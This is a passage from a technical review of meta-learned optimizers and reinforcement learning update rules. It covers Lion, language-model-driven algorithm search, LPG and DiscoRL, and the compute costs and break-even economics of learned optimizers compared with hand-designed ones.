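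Adam moves the steady weight 25 times as far as the noisy one, while Lion moves both the same distance. If the noisy weight's new gradient had been −0.3, the blend would have been −0.012 and Lion would have moved that weight a full step in the opposite direction, though the weight's stored average would still have been positive, at 0.0168.

Lion's sign operation fixes the size of every step, so an unfamiliar task can't make its updates too large. Celo2 gets similar protection from RMS normalization. Lion also stores one number per weight where Adam stores two, and Chen and colleagues measured its steps as 2 to 15% faster than those of AdamW and Adafactor. Nearly all the learned optimizers in earlier sections need more memory than Adam, more time, or both.

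SignSGD and its momentum variant had already used the sign in 2018, and Bello and colleagues had included the sign of the running average among their building blocks. Lion was new in using different averages for the update and the memory. When Chen and colleagues tested signed momentum with a single average on two vision transformers, it did worse than AdamW, while Lion did better than AdamW. Bello and colleagues' search couldn't have found this because its running averages were fixed.

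### The original gains

| Test | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet accuracy | 75.48% (AdamW) | 77.44% |
| Same model with strong image augmentation | 80.12% (AdamW) | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 76.34% (AdamW) | 76.45% |
| BASIC-L, an image–text model, ImageNet accuracy without fine-tuning | 85.7% (Adafactor) | 88.3% |
| Image generation at 256 × 256 (FID, lower is better) | 4.7 (AdamW) | 4.1 |
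| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, mean score on 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |

Lion's largest gains were on transformers for images. After pretraining on JFT, Google's large image collection, a vision transformer trained with Lion matched a model twice its size trained with AdamW, using as little as one-fifth of the pretraining compute. On the first model in the table, PowerSign reached 78.95% with strong augmentation, behind both AdamW and Lion.

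Lion's gains on language models mostly disappeared at scale. When training a model with 731 million weights on a small dataset of books, Lion needed half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Chen and colleagues then trained three models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on a much larger dataset and found no difference in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) between Lion and Adafactor. Lion's models scored slightly higher on language tasks, but the team says perplexity is arguably more reliable.

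Lion also works better with large batches. On ImageNet its best batch size was 4,096 images, compared with 256 for AdamW, and the team expects Lion to have no advantage over AdamW with batches under 64.

Even with only a draw at 7.5 billion weights, Lion transferred much better than VeLO, which began to fall behind at about 500 million. But the comparison strongly favors Lion, because Chen and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay for each task. They also started their search from AdamW, which already worked at that scale and gave Lion much of its ability to transfer.

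### Lion's later record

Google has used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. Independent comparisons have been less favorable to Lion. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each one carefully. It included Lion because the optimizer was already widely used.

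Wen and colleagues found that the fastest optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, all work on whole gradient matrices. Lion treats each weight separately and was not among them. Even the matrix-based optimizers were only 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, and 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. A twofold saving like the one Chen and colleagues saw on books is therefore unlikely to hold for language models in general.

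This result also shows a limit of the search space. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it lacked the functions needed to build advanced second-order optimizers such as Shampoo, which SOAP builds on. More compute would not have let the search find such optimizers. It improved on Adam within the family of rules that people had given it, but people working outside that family developed the better optimizers for language models.

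Because Lion's step size is fixed, a weight close to its best value still moves by the full learning rate and can keep jumping back and forth until the schedule reduces the rate. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that Lion's sign function can cause convergence problems in some models. A variant called RLion replaces the sign function with a smooth arctangent curve.

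### Language models that propose the candidates

Most random mutations are useless. In the searches that produced Lion, the great majority of new programs repeated earlier ones or had errors that the system had to catch before running them. A language model can propose more sensible changes because it was trained on a lot of code.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, traces the method to FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in its final form in 2024. FunSearch gives a language model some of the best programs so far, prompts it for a new version, runs that version and keeps it if it scores well. The language model replaces random mutation in an otherwise similar evolutionary loop. FunSearch found new heuristics for packing items into bins. A later system, EoH, evolves a written description of each idea alongside its code, and found better bin-packing heuristics with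 far fewer calls to the language model.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* later used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, to find new methods for computing strategies in games with several players. These methods converged better than the standard ones, but they don't train a neural network's weights the way Adam does.

The most direct attempt to find neural network optimizers is *OPTScientist* (2026), in which several language-model agents search for optimizers for pretraining transformers. The candidates are typed programs. Every value has a declared kind, such as a number or a matrix, so software can reject a program that combines incompatible values without using any training time. Lion's search had a similar check.

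Independent tests of optimizers designed by language models are hard to find, so it is too early to say whether these optimizers perform well on large models. The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that a convincing test would compare the new optimizer with equally tuned baselines, including Muon as well as AdamW, on models of at least a billion weights, since an optimizer's advantage over baselines tends to shrink as models grow.

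The compute needed for such a search also depends mostly on the trials. Lion's two rounds of searches involved roughly 200,000 trial runs of up to 20 minutes each. A language model that proposed useful candidates ten times as often might need only a tenth as many trials, which would save about 2,700 TPU-days, minus the compute used to run the language model. The winners would still need to be tested on larger tasks, because even a sensible-looking program can overfit to small ones.

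Using a language model also makes it much harder to tell how much human knowledge the search began with. Real and colleagues could list their 65 operations and check that derivatives were not among them. A current language model was probably trained on the papers on Adam, Shampoo, Lion and Muon, along with code for all of them. If it proposes orthogonalizing the gradient, it may be reproducing Muon from its training data. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a faster optimizer, but it makes the result weak evidence that search can discover learning rules on its own.

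Researchers also continue to run such searches without language models. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) represents each optimizer as a weighted combination of familiar operations on the gradient and its running averages, and evolves the combination on several tasks at once. The evolved optimizers outperformed Adam on image benchmarks. The operations come from optimizers that people had already designed, and the search mainly determines how to combine them.

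## 2018 to 2026: update rules meta-learned for reinforcement learning

Every optimizer described so far starts from the gradient of a loss that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, several groups have used the outer loop to learn the loss as well. The largest effort, Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (2025), found an update rule that beat hand-designed ones on Atari games, but the search for the rule used those same games.

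### What an agent's update rule contains

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. Its network outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action in the current state, and usually predictions too. The most common prediction is the value $v(s)$, the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Nobody supplies correct answers for these outputs, so the update rule has to build targets for them from the agent's own experience. An ordinary optimizer such as Adam then adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the targets.

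The standard target for the value is

$$\hat v(s_t) = r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Using one prediction as part of the target for another is called bootstrapping. Suppose state A leads to state B without any reward, and B then gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of B settles at 1 and the value of A at 0.9. If the rule left out the second term, the value of A would settle at 0, and the agent would see no reason to go there. A better learning rate would only get it to 0 sooner.

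In supervised learning, the labels fix what the network should output, and a learned optimizer mainly changes how quickly and how closely the network matches them. In reinforcement learning, an outer loop that sets the targets also changes what the agent learns. VeLO's poor results on the Ant walking task and Celo2's tie with AdamW on three Atari games are not evidence about learned targets, because PPO set the targets in both cases.

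### From Evolved Policy Gradients to LPG

In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), Houthooft and colleagues used evolution strategies to find a rule for updating the policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) classes this method as specific to one domain, because it was tested on simulated bodies similar to those in its meta-training. The paper also points out that earlier attempts of this kind all relied on value functions, which people had designed.

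Their own rule, Learned Policy Gradient or LPG, has no value function. The agent outputs its policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. LPG is an LSTM that reads a stretch of 20 steps backwards and returns two things for each step: a number $\hat\pi$ for the policy and a target $\hat y$ for the vector. With $\phi$ for the agent's weights, the update is

$$\Delta\phi \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a|s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\phi D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_\phi(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

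A positive $\hat\pi$ makes the chosen action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The second term moves $y$ towards its target, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the gap between them.

LPG's inputs are the rewards, the discount, an end-of-episode signal, the probability of the chosen action, and $y$ for the current and next states. They don't include the observations or the list of available actions, so the same rule can train an agent on a small grid or an Atari screen.

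The outer loop backpropagates through a few agent updates at a time and adjusts LPG's meta-parameters to raise the agent's reward after those updates. This is harder than learning a step size because $y$ has no effect on behavior until LPG has learned to use it. Oh and colleagues needed several penalties on extreme outputs to keep meta-training stable. They also had to tune the agents' learning rates separately for each environment during meta-training, because a rate too high in one environment and too low in another gives conflicting meta-gradients.

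Meta-training used 15 toy environments, of which ten were small grid worlds and five were chains in which the first action determines a reward at the end. In most of them the agent was a lookup table rather than a neural network. LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of these environments. A variant that replaced the learned predictions $y$ with an ordinary value function did much worse than LPG and wasn't clearly better than A2C, so most of the gain came from the learned predictions.

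The outer loop had learned something close to a value function. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as well as from a conventionally trained value function at the same discount factor. At lower discount factors, which give more weight to near-term rewards, it recovered them more accurately from $y$.

LPG's agents beat human scores in 14 Atari games, even though Atari is very different from the grid tasks with lookup tables on which LPG was meta-trained. LPG was still behind A2C overall. It learned slowly on Breakout and settled on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge, but it beat A2C on Tutankham. Users also have to choose its learning rate by hand for each new environment.

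The number of games with superhuman scores grew quickly as Oh and colleagues added toy environments to meta-training, and the delayed-reward chains helped in particular. Three years later, in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), Jackson, Jiang and colleagues still found a significant gap between how such rules performed on familiar and unfamiliar environments. They tried to narrow the gap by choosing the training environments automatically.

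Other researchers searched for readable formulas instead. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) evolved the loss function of an agent that learns values. Their search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which uses the bootstrapped target shown above, when it started from scratch on simple tasks. It found two new variants of DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm, when it started from DQN itself, and these worked well on other control tasks, grid worlds and Atari games. The search that produced Lion also started from a working algorithm.

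### How DiscoRL finds a rule

DiscoRL scales up LPG's approach. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a "meta-network" that defines the loss for an agent's policy and predictions. The search repeats four steps:

1. Hundreds of agents play in parallel, each in its own environment.
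2. The meta-network, which all the agents share, turns each agent's rewards and outputs into a loss.
3. Each agent updates its weights to reduce that loss.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agents perform and changes the meta-network to improve that performance.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents follow a random update rule.

Step 4 needs a meta-gradient. As in LPG, it comes from the chain rule. If $\theta$ stands for the meta-parameters, $\phi_K$ for an agent's weights after $K$ updates and $G$ for the reward it then earns, the meta-gradient is

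$$\frac{dG}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial \phi_K}\cdot\frac{d\phi_K}{d\theta}$$

The first factor is the effect of the agent's weights on its reward. The outer loop can't differentiate through a video game, so it estimates this effect from play, using the same kind of method as hand-designed algorithms. The second factor is the effect of the update rule on the weights, which the outer loop computes by backpropagating through the $K$ updates.

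Suppose the rule and the agent have one parameter each. If raising $\theta$ by 0.01 raises $\phi_K$ by 0.02, and each unit of $\phi_K$ adds 5 to the reward, this agent's meta-gradient is $2 \times 5 = 10$. If an agent in another game has a meta-gradient of −4, the average is 3, so the outer loop raises $\theta$ even though this makes the rule slightly worse for the second game. Averaging over a varied population therefore favors changes that help in many environments.

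Backpropagating through network updates takes a lot of memory because it needs intermediate results from every update. The DiscoRL team reduced memory use by recomputing some results instead of storing them, using lower-precision arithmetic, and moving parameters off the chip until they were needed.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) gives the dimensions of the released version, Disco103. Its agents output a policy, 600 numbers with no assigned meaning, the outputs of a small model conditioned on actions, and a conventional value estimate, which LPG did not use. The meta-network contains one recurrent network that processes each stretch of play and another, with 128 units, that keeps a memory throughout the agent's training. VeLO's LSTM also keeps a memory across a training run.

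### About 84 TPU-months

Luo cites the *Nature* paper for the compute behind Disco103, which was 2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so this comes to

$$1{,}024 \text{ chips} \times 60 \text{ hours} = 61{,}440 \text{ chip-hours} \approx 84 \text{ TPU-months,}$$

about one forty-eighth of VeLO's figure and close to the 3,000 TPU-days (99 TPU-months) behind Lion. At the chip's peak speed it would be $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or less than a tenth of GPT-3's training. The true number must be lower, because simulated games and recurrent networks don't keep a TPU fully busy. The figure covers only the successful search.

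### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

The DiscoRL team ran two searches, which differ in their environments:

| Rule | Used for discovery | Tested without further meta-training |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

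*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. Atari scores usually put random play at 0 and a human player at 1, so the typical agent was far beyond human level. But the search that produced Disco57 used these same 57 games. Although the agents started from scratch, the outer loop had optimized the rule entirely for training agents on these games. VeLO's results on VeLOdrome need the same caution.

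The results on new environments are therefore more informative about transfer. The DiscoRL team describes the rules as matching or beating the state of the art on a number of benchmarks, and as working in environments with very different observations and actions. The rules also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than those in the search. In a commentary on the paper in *Nature*, the machine learning researcher Lehman (2025) makes the narrower claim that the rules beat a number of hand-designed algorithms on the benchmarks used in the search and on some new ones. Even by this account, they did better than LPG, which lost to A2C outside its toy environments.

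### More environments, and more kinds of them

In the DiscoRL experiments, the rules improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. For example, Disco103, which added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the training environments, was stronger than Disco57. But this increased the number and variety of environments at the same time, so we can't tell from that comparison which of these changes mattered most. LPG's results suggest that variety has its own effect, since one kind of toy problem improved transfer more than others.

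The broader search behind Disco103's gain also left fewer unseen benchmarks for testing. ProcGen and DMLab-30 were used to discover Disco103 but not Disco57, so only three of the listed benchmarks can show whether the broader search improved transfer. Adding still more benchmarks to the search would produce a strong rule but leave little to test it on. One way around this is to generate tasks procedurally, as *DiscoGen* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for algorithm discovery, with several forms of reinforcement learning among the domains.

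### How this differs from the evidence on VeLO and Celo2

DiscoRL is evidence that an outer loop can find good objectives, but it provides little evidence about learned step sizes because a conventional optimizer still applies the updates. That optimizer's learning rate still matters. On one of Luo's small tasks, Disco103 had a final score of 0.974 with a learning rate of 0.01. With a rate of 0.0003, it reached 0.995 but took several times as long to reach its own final level.

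Learning the targets may also bring larger gains. In supervised learning, the training loss is already close to what the user wants, so the outer loop can only find a better way to reduce it. On GPT-2, Celo2's learned rule barely differed from Muon. In reinforcement learning, the user wants reward, and value functions and their targets are only the means people chose to get it. Other choices could easily be better.

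However, failures are harder to notice than with a learned optimizer, where the training loss rises or stops falling. When a rule sets its own targets, an agent can match them ever more closely while playing badly, so the problem is visible only in the rewards.

DiscoRL's meta-training tasks were also closer in size to the tasks it was later tested on. VeLO and Celo2 learned from tiny models and then had to train models thousands of times as large. DiscoRL's search used full Atari games from the start, and an agent needs a lot of experience to learn those. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than LPG's that a search on toy problems can produce a rule that works on serious ones.

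Lehman's main reservation is how much people still contributed. He thinks the chief advance was how the meta-network represents a learning rule, which gave the outer loop a space of rules large enough to include new ones and smooth enough to search. Anything outside that space would need new human ideas. He also doubts that meta-gradients, which produce a single line of small improvements, will lead to unlimited innovation. A better rule for maximizing reward also doesn't help people specify the right reward, which he considers one of the field's hardest problems.

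### Four ways to run the search

LPG and DiscoRL both use meta-gradients. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared other meta-learning methods by applying them to four learned components. One was LPG. Another, LPO, replaces the part of PPO that discourages large changes to the policy. The other two were learned optimizers. OPEN takes extra inputs for each weight, such as the progress of training and how inactive the neuron that the weight feeds has become, while the simpler optimizer does not.

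The basic method was black-box search, which sets the parameters of a neural network through evolution strategies or, for LPG, meta-gradients. The team then tried distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first on made-up inputs, and symbolic distillation, which fits a formula to the first network. In the fourth method, OpenAI's language model o3-mini received a hand-designed algorithm, proposed changes in code, saw the scores and tried again. Goldie and colleagues summarize the costs as follows:

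| Method | Simulated experience | Search time | Speed of the result | Scales to complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box search | High | Slow | Slow | Best |
| Distillation, same size | None extra | Slow | Slow | Good |
| Distillation, half the width | None extra | Medium | Medium | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Bad |
| Language model | Low | Fast | Fast | Medium |

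The distillation methods need a finished black-box rule to imitate, so "none extra" means on top of the black-box search.

The methods in the first and last rows need very different amounts of simulation. Evolution strategies used a population of 64, and one training run on Ant takes 30 million simulated steps, so a single outer step needs 1.9 billion if each member trains one agent to the end. A language model typically tries tens of algorithms in a whole search, and 30 runs of the same length would need 0.9 billion simulated steps, which is less than one outer step of evolution strategies.

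The team meta-trained most of the components on either Ant or four simplified Atari games, and then tested them on other games and simulated bodies. No method generalized best everywhere:

- For LPO, the language model's rules were the worst on the training environments and the best on new ones.
- For the simple optimizer, the language model won on both.
- For OPEN without a memory, the language model failed badly, as did symbolic distillation. OPEN has many unusual inputs, and much of the proposed code produced errors.
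- For OPEN with a memory, the black-box version did well on its training games but had overfitted to them. The language model's version transferred better.
- For LPG, distillation improved the average on new games, though the uncertainty was large. The team couldn't use the language model, because no known algorithm was close enough to LPG to start from.

The language model's update rules transferred well mostly because of their starting points. Its LPO rules resembled PPO, and its best replacement for OPEN was very similar to Adam. PPO and Adam already work across many tasks, so a small change to either is likely to work across them too. The optimizers it proposed also had a learning rate tuned for each test environment, unlike the black-box ones.

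Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, without tuning its settings. They trained 16 agents with each finished rule, which measures that rule well but not the method that found it. A second search with the same method could have changed some of these rankings. They recommend language models when a good starting algorithm exists and the inputs are easy to understand, and black-box search for rules with many inputs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) also uses language models to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms.

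### Outside tests of Disco103

The DiscoRL team released the code and Disco103's meta-parameters, so others can test the rule without running the search themselves. Independent repetitions of the search or of the Atari result are hard to find. Luo tried the released rule on the Atari game Pong, but all 30 runs stayed near the lowest possible score. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network output only zeros on a set of test images. This suggests a fault in the setup, so we can learn little about the rule from these runs, except that it may not be easy to use.

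Most of Luo's preprint uses much simpler games. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. When Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant, Disco103 kept a score of at least 0.8 for constants from 0.001 to 1,000. When the rule's long-term memory was reset to zero after each update, it did so only for constants from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule adapt to small rewards. Hand-designed algorithms often lack this kind of robustness. A2C's score fell to 0.002 when rewards were 1,000 times larger, although a standard normalization method restored it to 0.996.

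In another experiment, Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN came from how much old data each agent kept. Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions halfway through training on Catch. Disco103's average score after the switch was 0.516 higher than DQN's when DQN learned from a store of 100,000 old steps, most of them from before the reversal. DQN led by 0.090 when its store was the same size as Disco103's, and by 0.315 when Luo emptied DQN's store at the switch.

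Disco103 was not consistently better on the other small tasks. It scored higher than DQN on a version of Catch that never resets (0.939 to 0.769) but lower on a tracking task (0.731 to 0.964). On an exploration test, it solved 12 of 15 runs at the greatest depth it could usually manage, while A2C and DQN solved 11. These tasks are very different from the complex games used to develop Disco103, but a general-purpose rule should do well on them too.

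Luo and Li (2026) tested a larger change in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*. The search that produced Disco103 had used agents that learn alone, and Luo and Li used the rule to train an agent whose partner was also learning. Their main baseline was MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. On a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 had overtaken it after about 1.05 million.

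In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO's agents scored 18.49 with the partners they had trained with and 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, which Luo and Li present as a large advantage. However, they also report that training lowered MAPPO's score with unfamiliar partners by 9.81 points and that Disco103's change was 6.43 points better, so training must have lowered Disco103's score too, by about 3.4 points. The two systems also differ in network size and in how they store experience, so the update rule may not explain the whole difference.

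## Whether meta-training pays for itself against hand-designed optimizers

Meta-training is worthwhile if the resulting optimizer saves more compute in later training runs than meta-training used. VeLO would have had to be used for thousands of TPU-months of later training to recover its meta-training compute. The learned optimizers of 2026 could recover theirs within one research project if they save any compute, but nobody has yet shown that they do so on large language models compared with the best hand-designed optimizers.

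### The break-even condition

Let $M$ be the compute used for meta-training, and let $s$ be the fraction of compute that the learned optimizer saves on later runs, after allowing for its slower steps. Runs that would otherwise cost $C$ then cost $(1-s)C$, a saving of $sC$. The search breaks even when $sC = M$, or

$$C = \frac{M}{s}$$

| Optimizer | $M$ | $C$ at $s = 0.5$ | $C$ at $s = 0.1$ | $C$ at $s = 0.01$ |
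|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | 8,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 9 | 45 | 450 |

If $s$ is zero or negative, no amount of use repays the search.

The difficulty with VeLO is finding enough training to use it on. It falls behind hand-designed optimizers above roughly 500 million weights, so $s$ is negative for very large models, a few of which could easily use up 40,000 TPU-months. The savings have to come from small models. VeLOdrome tasks take less than an hour each on one chip. If VeLO saved half an hour per task, it would have to train about 5.8 million such models to save as many chip-hours as its meta-training used, which was 2.9 million.

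Celo2 does not have this problem. Its 1.3-billion-weight test run took about $10^{20}$ operations, or about 70 hours on a GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations per second. Saving 6 or 7% on that one run would offset the compute used in the final search. Including the dozen or so other versions that the team meta-trained for its ablations raises $M$ to more than 50 GPU-hours. That is still small enough that whether meta-training is worthwhile depends on whether $s$ is above zero.

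### What goes into the saving

Suppose the learned optimizer needs $1/k$ as many steps as the hand-designed one to reach the same loss, and each of its steps takes $r$ times as long. If the user also has to make $n_1$ full-length runs to tune the learned optimizer and $n_0$ to tune the other, then

$$s = 1 - \frac{n_1}{n_0}\cdot\frac{r}{k}$$

With equal tuning, halving the number of steps gives $s = 0.5$ if the steps take the same time, 0.35 if they take 1.3 times as long, and zero if they take twice as long.

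Avoiding tuning can save more than training faster. Someone who would otherwise try 15 learning rates for Adam can replace those 15 runs with one run of VeLO. Even if VeLO needs as many steps as Adam and each step takes three times as long, $s$ is $1 - 3/15 = 0.8$. If each Adam run takes an hour, VeLO saves 12 hours per task and would break even after about 243,000 tasks, a large number that a popular optimizer could still reach.

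Few people tune large models this way. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues tuned optimizers on models with up to 520 million weights and fitted curves to predict the best settings for larger ones. For AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full sweep. The tuning that a learned optimizer could avoid is therefore a small part of the compute used in a very large run. Celo2 still needs some tuning, because the user has to choose its learning rate.

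The same formula applies to VeLO's fine-tuning experiment on one small transformer, in which five days on 16 accelerators raised the speedup over Adam from 3.2 to 4.2. The fine-tuned version needs 24% fewer steps than ordinary VeLO, so it would take about 8,000 accelerator-hours of training that transformer or similar models to recover the 1,920 spent on fine-tuning. A group that trains such models every day might reach that, but most users would spend more compute on fine-tuning than they saved.

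### Measured overhead

*Pylo*, the paper on the PyLO library, has the most useful timings for current hardware. The table shows milliseconds per full training step, with the ratio to Adam in brackets. The simple rule in the table is the per-weight design from *Practical tradeoffs*.

| Workload | Adam | Muon | Simple learned rule | VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 87M weights, 32 images, one A100 | 60.6 | — | 155.2 (2.56) | 168.6 (2.78) |
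| GPT-2, 356M weights, 4 sequences of 1,024, one A100 | 609.8 | — | 908.7 (1.49) | 873.4 (1.43) |
| Language model, 125M weights, four H100s, optimizer work repeated on each | 99.9 | 106.9 (1.07) | 136.5 (1.37) | 127.7 (1.28) |
| Same model, optimizer work divided among the GPUs | 95.9 | 98.1 (1.02) | 104.7 (1.09) | 108.7 (1.13) |

These times were measured after a major rewrite of the code. In ordinary PyTorch code, the first workload took 812.5 milliseconds per step with the simple rule and 644.5 with VeLO, both more than ten times as long as with Adam.

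Most of that time went into moving data. The ordinary code computes about 39 inputs for every weight, writes them all to the GPU's main memory, and reads them back to rescale them and run the small network. PyLO's version computes the inputs twice instead of storing them, which is faster. The first pass computes each input in the processor's fastest memory and keeps only a running total of its squared values. The second pass recomputes the inputs, rescales them with those totals, runs the network and updates the weight.

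It also saves a lot of memory. For a model with 913 million weights, 39 inputs at four bytes each would fill 142 gigabytes if they were all stored at once. The older JAX code ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU at about this size, while PyLO's version could train the model. The optimizer's permanent storage takes additional memory. Celo2 stores more than Adam, which lowers $s$ further if the difference forces a user onto more chips. PyLO can spread the stored averages across GPUs, which reduces the memory needed on each one but makes steps slightly slower.

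The last row of the table is closest to large-scale training in practice. Each GPU updates only its share of the weights and sends the results to the others, so the four GPUs don't all repeat the same calculation. With more GPUs, the overhead should shrink further. Metz and colleagues had estimated an overhead of only about 2% for VeLO on a model with 540 billion weights.

Even a small overhead matters when the speedup is small. The table below shows what $s$ would be for two assumed speedups in steps, with equal tuning. The first three rows use the ratios from the divided four-GPU test, and the Celo2 row uses the ratio from its own paper.

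| Optimizer | Step time relative to Adam | $s$ if $k = 1.4$ | $s$ if $k = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Simple learned rule | 1.09 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| VeLO | 1.13 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Celo2 | 1.3 | 0.07 | −0.18 |

PyLO's team also used the library to train two larger models. On a language model with 355 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens, VeLO reached a loss of 2.89, compared with 2.91 for Adam with a cosine schedule and 3.18 for μLO. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, VeLO reached about 78.4% accuracy and Adam 77.2%. These results are good evidence for VeLO from outside Google, and considerably more favorable than the 2023 audit. But if VeLO's steps took 13% longer, Adam could train for 13% more steps in the same time, which might well close the 0.02 gap in the language model's loss.

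μLO diverged on the vision transformer after 65,000 steps, having met no run longer than 1,000 in meta-training. A hand-designed cosine schedule kept it stable for all 150,000 steps and raised its accuracy from a peak of 62% to 71%, still well below Adam.

### What each search cost and how far its result reached

The next table lists the main systems in this reference. The third column gives each system's most demanding success outside the conditions of its search, and a dash means no cost figure is readily available.

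| System | Search cost | Largest success outside its range | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2016 | — | Twice the width and twice the run length | Failed with ReLU units |
| RNNprop, 2017 | — | Runs 20 times as long | Behind tuned optimizers by 10,000 steps |
| Hierarchical optimizer, 2017 | At least 10 billion inner steps on tiny problems | First 10,000–20,000 steps on ImageNet | Then stopped making progress |
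| Learned optimizer of 2020 | 5,000 CPU-years | Trained copies of itself for 10,000 outer steps | Very poor results on a minority of familiar tasks |
| VeLO, 2022 | Up to 4,000 TPU-months | Slightly ahead of Adam on a 355M-weight language model | Falls behind above about 500M weights or near 200,000 steps |
| μLO, 2024 | 103 GPU-hours | Networks 8 times as wide, runs 25 times as long | Diverged after 65,000 steps on a vision transformer |
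| Celo, 2025 | 24 GPU-hours | Models about 5,000 times as large | Unstable on larger MLCommons workloads |
| Celo2, 2026 | 4.5 GPU-hours | Stable on a 1.3B-weight language model | No clear gain over Muon at 124M weights |
| Celo2 with ELO, 2026 | 6.4 GPU-hours | Beat Muon at 124M weights | Lost to Muon at 1.3B |
| Recombined gradient history, 2026 | 0.87 GPU-hours | Runs 625 times as long | Worse than Adam on language models when it updated every weight |
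| PowerSign, 2017 | Under 100 CPU-days | Slightly better than Adam in a translation system | Worse than Adam on a small language model |
| AutoML-Zero, 2020 | 137 core-years | Full-size images, after retuning its constants | Some evolved constants failed on larger inputs |
| Lion, 2023 | 3,000 TPU-days | Level with Adafactor at 7.5B weights | Its lag behind AdamW grows with model size |
| LPG, 2020 | — | Above human scores in 14 Atari games | Behind a standard algorithm on Atari overall |
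| Disco103, 2025 | 84 TPU-months | Strong results on three unseen benchmarks | Well behind DQN on a small tracking task |

VeLO's meta-training took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2's, but this ratio is not a reliable comparison of compute because the chips differ and neither search kept them busy. Converting between GPUs by their listed speeds wouldn't fix this, since Celo2's recipe took longer on an H100 than on the slower L40S. VeLO's meta-training probably used less arithmetic than GPT-3's training, despite its long chip time.

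Most of the figures also leave out failed searches and researchers' time, which for the newest systems cost much more than the reported amount. Renting a GPU for 4.5 hours costs less than an hour of a researcher's salary, and Moudgil and colleagues spent far more than an hour on the design. Muon had no meta-training, but designing it also took its inventors' time and test runs. A full account would include the human work behind both learned and hand-designed optimizers, and nobody seems to have published one.

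The table shows little relation between the amount of meta-training and how well the resulting optimizer generalizes. Celo2 used a tiny fraction of VeLO's meta-training but was stable on a larger language model than VeLO could handle. This was partly because people supplied the normalization, the matrix step and the schedule, which left less for meta-training to learn. That helps users, but it also makes $s$ harder to credit to meta-training. The fair comparison for Celo2 is Muon, which has the same matrix step. Muon matched Celo2's final loss on GPT-2, so $s$ against Muon is close to zero before counting Celo2's extra memory.

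### The competition from hand-designed optimizers

Hand-designed optimizers have also improved since VeLO. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, the MLCommons benchmark whose time-to-target protocol Rezk and colleagues used to audit VeLO.

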